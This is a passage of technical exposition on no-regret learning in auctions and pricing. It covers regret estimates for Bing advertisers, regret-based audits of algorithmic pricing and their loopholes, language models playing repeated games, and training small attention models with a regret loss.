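The calculation assumes that a click is worth the same all week. If the value varies, a bidder that responds well to its type can appear to have regret. Suppose an item is worth 1 to a bidder during the day and 0.4 at night. The highest rival bid is 0.6 during the day and 0.5 at night, and the winner pays the rival's bid. The bidder buys only during the day and earns 0.2 per round on average. No constant bid would have earned more than 0.15, so its actual regret is negative.

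A bidder wins half its auctions at a price of 0.6, when a constant bid of 0.55 would have won the other half at 0.5. An analyst who assumes the item's value is constant concludes that the bidder's regret is at least 0.05 per auction, whatever that value is. Some of the Bing ads with apparent regret may have been well-run campaigns whose clicks were worth more at certain hours.

These advertisers were only partly type-aware. They could set a separate bid for each ad and keyword, which resembles running one learner per type. But they couldn't change a bid between one search and the next, so each bid covered many auctions and couldn't reflect anything that varied among them.

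Software that chooses its bids with exponential weights has a proven regret bound, and advertising platforms supply much of the feedback it needs by reporting how many clicks other bids would have won and at what cost. The Bing data don't show which algorithms the advertisers used.

### Predicting the next bid

If advertisers learn this way, a model of a no-regret learner should predict their bids. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, tested this on two weeks of Bing data covering 13 keywords and several thousand bidders. They estimated each bidder's value from its regret. They then assumed that the bidder used gradient ascent, moving its bid a small step each hour in whichever direction would have raised its profit, and estimated the step size from past bids.

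In one test, the models learned from the first 90% of each bidder's hours and predicted the rest, about 20 hours on average. In another, they learned from night-time bids and predicted bids on days when the bidder bid significantly more. The errors are average percentages of the true bid:

| Prediction method | Similar conditions | Night to day |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, using past bids | 10.4% | 20.3% |
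| Prophet, a forecasting tool from Facebook | 11.4% | 19.1% |
| Neural network, using past bids | 11.7% | 22.6% |
| Gradient ascent | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Best reply to the previous hour | 27.4% | 19.7% |

Gradient ascent did about as well as the machine-learning methods when conditions stayed the same, and better when they changed. Particularly in the first test, it also did better than the traditional equilibrium model, which assumes that bidders always best-respond to the latest conditions. This is evidence against that model for these bidders.

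The night-to-day test is weaker evidence for no regret. Gradient ascent used data on current clicks and costs, which the methods based on past bids didn't have. When Noti and Syrgkanis gave the neural network the same kind of data, its error fell to only slightly above that of gradient ascent. So the test mainly shows that bidders adjust gradually to market conditions, which they can do and still have substantial regret.

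The average prediction error fell further, from 12.0% to 10.8% under similar conditions, when the model allowed bidders to value their ads' visibility as well as profit from clicks. This makes regret harder to measure, because an advertiser that deliberately pays for visibility will appear to have regret if the analyst counts only profit from clicks.

### Auditing pricing software

When a pricing algorithm is a neural network, a regulator can learn little from its code about whether it will price competitively. Simulated tests can miss behavior that appears only in real use, as the Volkswagen emissions scandal showed. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes auditing the seller's own records instead.

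In each round, the algorithm logs the probability it gave to each possible price, the price it drew and the resulting sales. The auditor doesn't need the rivals' prices. It also doesn't know the seller's cost $c$, only a range that contains it. Write $\pi^t$ for the price probabilities in round $t$, $x^t(p)$ for the sales at price $p$, and $\sigma$ for a rule that replaces each price with another. The audit estimates the lowest swap regret that any cost in the range would imply:

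$$\min_{c}\;\max_{\sigma}\;\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi^t}\Big[(\sigma(p)-c)\,x^t(\sigma(p))-(p-c)\,x^t(p)\Big].$$

The log records sales only at the price the seller charged. The auditor estimates sales at the other prices as Exp3 does, by dividing the recorded sales by the probability that the seller would choose the price charged.

Hartline and colleagues use swap regret because a seller with private information can keep prices high without ordinary regret. In their example, two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and the buyer's values for their goods are uniform between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose the seller with the higher cost always charges 0.66. The other seller can tell when a buyer values both goods at 0.5 or less, and it charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. It has no ordinary regret, because it earns 0.178 on average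 and its best single price would earn 0.177. But it has positive swap regret, because it would have earned 0.191 if it had charged 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

According to Hartline's review, the audit can pass sellers with swap regret up to $\bar r$ and fail those above $2\bar r$, with a probability of error of at most $\delta$, after a number of rounds proportional to

$$\Big(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\underline\alpha\,\bar r}\Big)^2\ln\frac{k}{\delta}.$$

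Here $k$ is the number of price levels, $\bar p$ the highest price, and $\underline\alpha$ the lowest probability with which the seller tries any price. Halving the target regret or $\underline\alpha$ quadruples the number of rounds. Doubling the number of prices also roughly quadruples it, or multiplies it by about 16 if the seller spreads the same total exploration over twice as many prices.

For ten prices up to 1, a target regret of 0.05, an error probability of 5% and a 1% chance of trying each price, the expression comes to about 2.1 billion rounds, or almost six years for a seller with a million customers a day. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a small shop could never generate enough data. More exploration shortens the audit but reduces the seller's profit and uses up some of the regret the audit allows.

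Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, remove the requirement that sellers try every price. Their test uses the highest regret compatible with the data. For example, suppose a seller with no costs always charges 0.6 or 0.4, and sells to 30% of buyers at 0.6 and 60% at 0.4. If sales never rise with price, a price of 0.5 could have sold to as many as 60% of buyers, for a profit of 0.30 per buyer instead of 0.18 or 0.24. Because the seller has never tried 0.5, the test includes this possible profit when calculating its regret. The seller can then decide which other prices are worth trying to show that its regret is low.

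### How a non-competitive seller can pass

A seller can pass the audit despite having regret if the auditor evaluates it at whichever plausible cost makes its regret lowest. Suppose a seller has a cost of 0.1 and a share $1-p$ of buyers accept a price of $p$. Its best price is 0.55. If it charges 0.75, its true regret is 0.04. But 0.75 is the best price for a seller with a cost of 0.5, so if the auditor considers that cost possible, the seller passes with zero measured regret.

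Hartline reports that in simulations for the 2025 paper, Q-learning sellers passed the audit after settling on prices that would have been competitive at higher costs. Hartline, Long and Zhang note that a platform that already asks sellers for their costs could close much of this gap in the audit by testing prices against the reported figures. An algorithm's owner could still report a false cost.

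Sellers can also pass the audit by ignoring information. Suppose a hotel in a business district has more demand on weekdays but always charges the same price. Its log then contains no evidence that it knows what day it is, so its swap regret equals its ordinary regret, and it passes if it has chosen the best single price. The audit therefore can't distinguish a seller that doesn't know its type from one that does and pretends not to.

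Without an audit, low regret is only an assumption about pricing software, and the available evidence gives reason to doubt it. Hartline, Long and Zhang cite a study of German petrol stations in which prices rose substantially after both firms in a local duopoly switched to algorithmic pricing. The study doesn't measure the algorithms' regret, so it can't show whether they were bad learners, had learned to avoid price wars, or had low regret at high prices.

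### Language models in repeated games

In 2024, Chanwoo Park and co-authors measured the regret of language models in online-learning problems and repeated games. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) summarises the failures found in that study. When payoffs didn't come from a fixed distribution, total regret could grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so regret per round didn't shrink. The paper also cites tests from 2024 and 2025 in which models explored too little without outside help and adapted badly when conditions changed. Too little exploration is a particular problem in bandit tasks, where an agent sees only the payoff of the option it chose. The models tested are now old, so the results are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

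In the routing experiment of Goodyear and colleagues, one model's regret could be negligible or large depending on how the prompt presented the history. A regret measurement therefore applies to a model together with its prompt and memory, and changing either could invalidate it.

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, in which defecting always gives a higher payoff than cooperating in a given round. Each player received 6 if both cooperated and 2 if both defected, while a lone defector received 10 and the other player nothing. The models' cooperation changed when the researchers multiplied every payoff by 0.1 or 10, and also depended on whether the prompt was in English or Vietnamese. Exponential weights divides payoffs by their maximum, so rescaling them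 wouldn't change its choices.

Huynh and colleagues didn't measure regret, but it can be calculated from the payoffs. Each time a model cooperates, its total regret rises by 4 if the other player cooperates and by 2 otherwise. Ten rounds are far too few to test for no-regret learning, because the exponential-weights bound for this game is still 5.3 per round, which is more than the largest per-round regret a player can have.

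Kang ran longer games with a newer model, Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open one. Two copies of the model played each of five games for at least 200 rounds, after which each further round took place with probability 0.75. Kang repeated every game 20 times and compared three ways of choosing an action:

- The model answered directly, with its reasoning switched off.
- The model predicted the opponent's next action and then chose its own.
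- The model guessed the opponent's strategy from a list, and the program simulated the rest of the game to choose a plan.

The results show how often play in rounds 190 to 200 matched an equilibrium. In the prompt, Kang described the cooperative target, a specific pattern of play, and told the agents to expect their opponent to follow it.

| Procedure | Any equilibrium action | Cooperative target | Cooperative target, payoffs unknown |
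|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 100% in four games, 0% in one | 0% | 0–10% |
| Predict, then act | 100% | 0% | 0–15% |
| Infer a strategy, then plan | 100% | 99.5–100% | 73–79% |

In the last column, agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations.

The experiment measured how closely the agents followed an equilibrium of the repeated game. Players can follow such an equilibrium and still have regret, as the two wireless devices did. In Kang's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperating players earn 3 each, but a player who always defected against a cooperator would earn 5. The planning agents ended up cooperating, so they had a regret of about 2 in each late round. The other agents ended up defecting, so they earned nothing but had no regret. An auditor who judged the agents by ordinary regret would therefore prefer the defecting agents, even though they earned less.

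In one of the market-like games, a seller that always supplied high quality to a willing buyer also had a regret of 1 per round. A better planner may therefore be less likely to satisfy the no-regret assumption when it expects its opponent to react.

None of these experiments gave an agent a type that changed from round to round. A language model's prompt can state its type, so the model might respond to its type without any special design. But to show that its play approaches a Bayesian CCE, an analyst would need to measure its regret separately for each type, such as each of the 1,024 possible sets of available markets when there are ten markets.

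### Training for low regret

Developers could also train models to have low regret. Park and co-authors (2024) proposed a "regret loss", which penalises a model for its regret on randomly generated sequences of payoffs and doesn't use examples of a no-regret algorithm.

Park and Ozdaglar analyze what this does to a very small model with one layer of attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine information from earlier text. The model receives the losses of every action in every past round and outputs a probability for each action. They prove that the training has a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, at which the model plays action $a$ in round $t$ with probability

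$$\pi_t(a)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\kappa\sum_{s<t}\ell_s(a)\Big),$$

where $\ell_s(a)$ is the action's loss in round $s$ and $\kappa$ is roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. This is exponential weights, written for losses instead of payoffs. The usual regret bound therefore applies, and if every player uses such a model, average play approaches the set of CCEs. A larger version with one attention unit per action has a similar stationary point that gives no swap regret.

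A stationary point is only a place where training could stop, so Park and Ozdaglar also trained models from random starting points. With three actions and 20 rounds, the one-layer model's probabilities differed from those of exponential weights by 2.7% of the total on average. Models with two and four layers had regrets of 0.219 and 0.216 per round in a test where one action was better on average, compared with 0.351 for choosing at random.

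The trained models then played each other at a weighted form of rock-paper-scissors. After 20 rounds, a one-layer model could have gained up to 0.083 per round by switching to a fixed action, a two-layer model up to 0.047 and a four-layer model up to 0.065. The figure for random play was 0.111. The models had therefore moved towards a CCE but were still some way from it, and adding layers didn't always bring them closer.

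The proofs cover models that receive the loss of every action, whereas a bidder or seller often sees only its own result. The size of $\kappa$ also depends on the number of rounds, so a model trained for 20 rounds would react too strongly to each result if it were used for 20,000. Park and Ozdaglar report that, in related work, further training with regret-based signals improved how language models adapt in single-agent tasks. Low regret would then be a training goal for such a model, but the proof for the one-layer model wouldn't apply to it.
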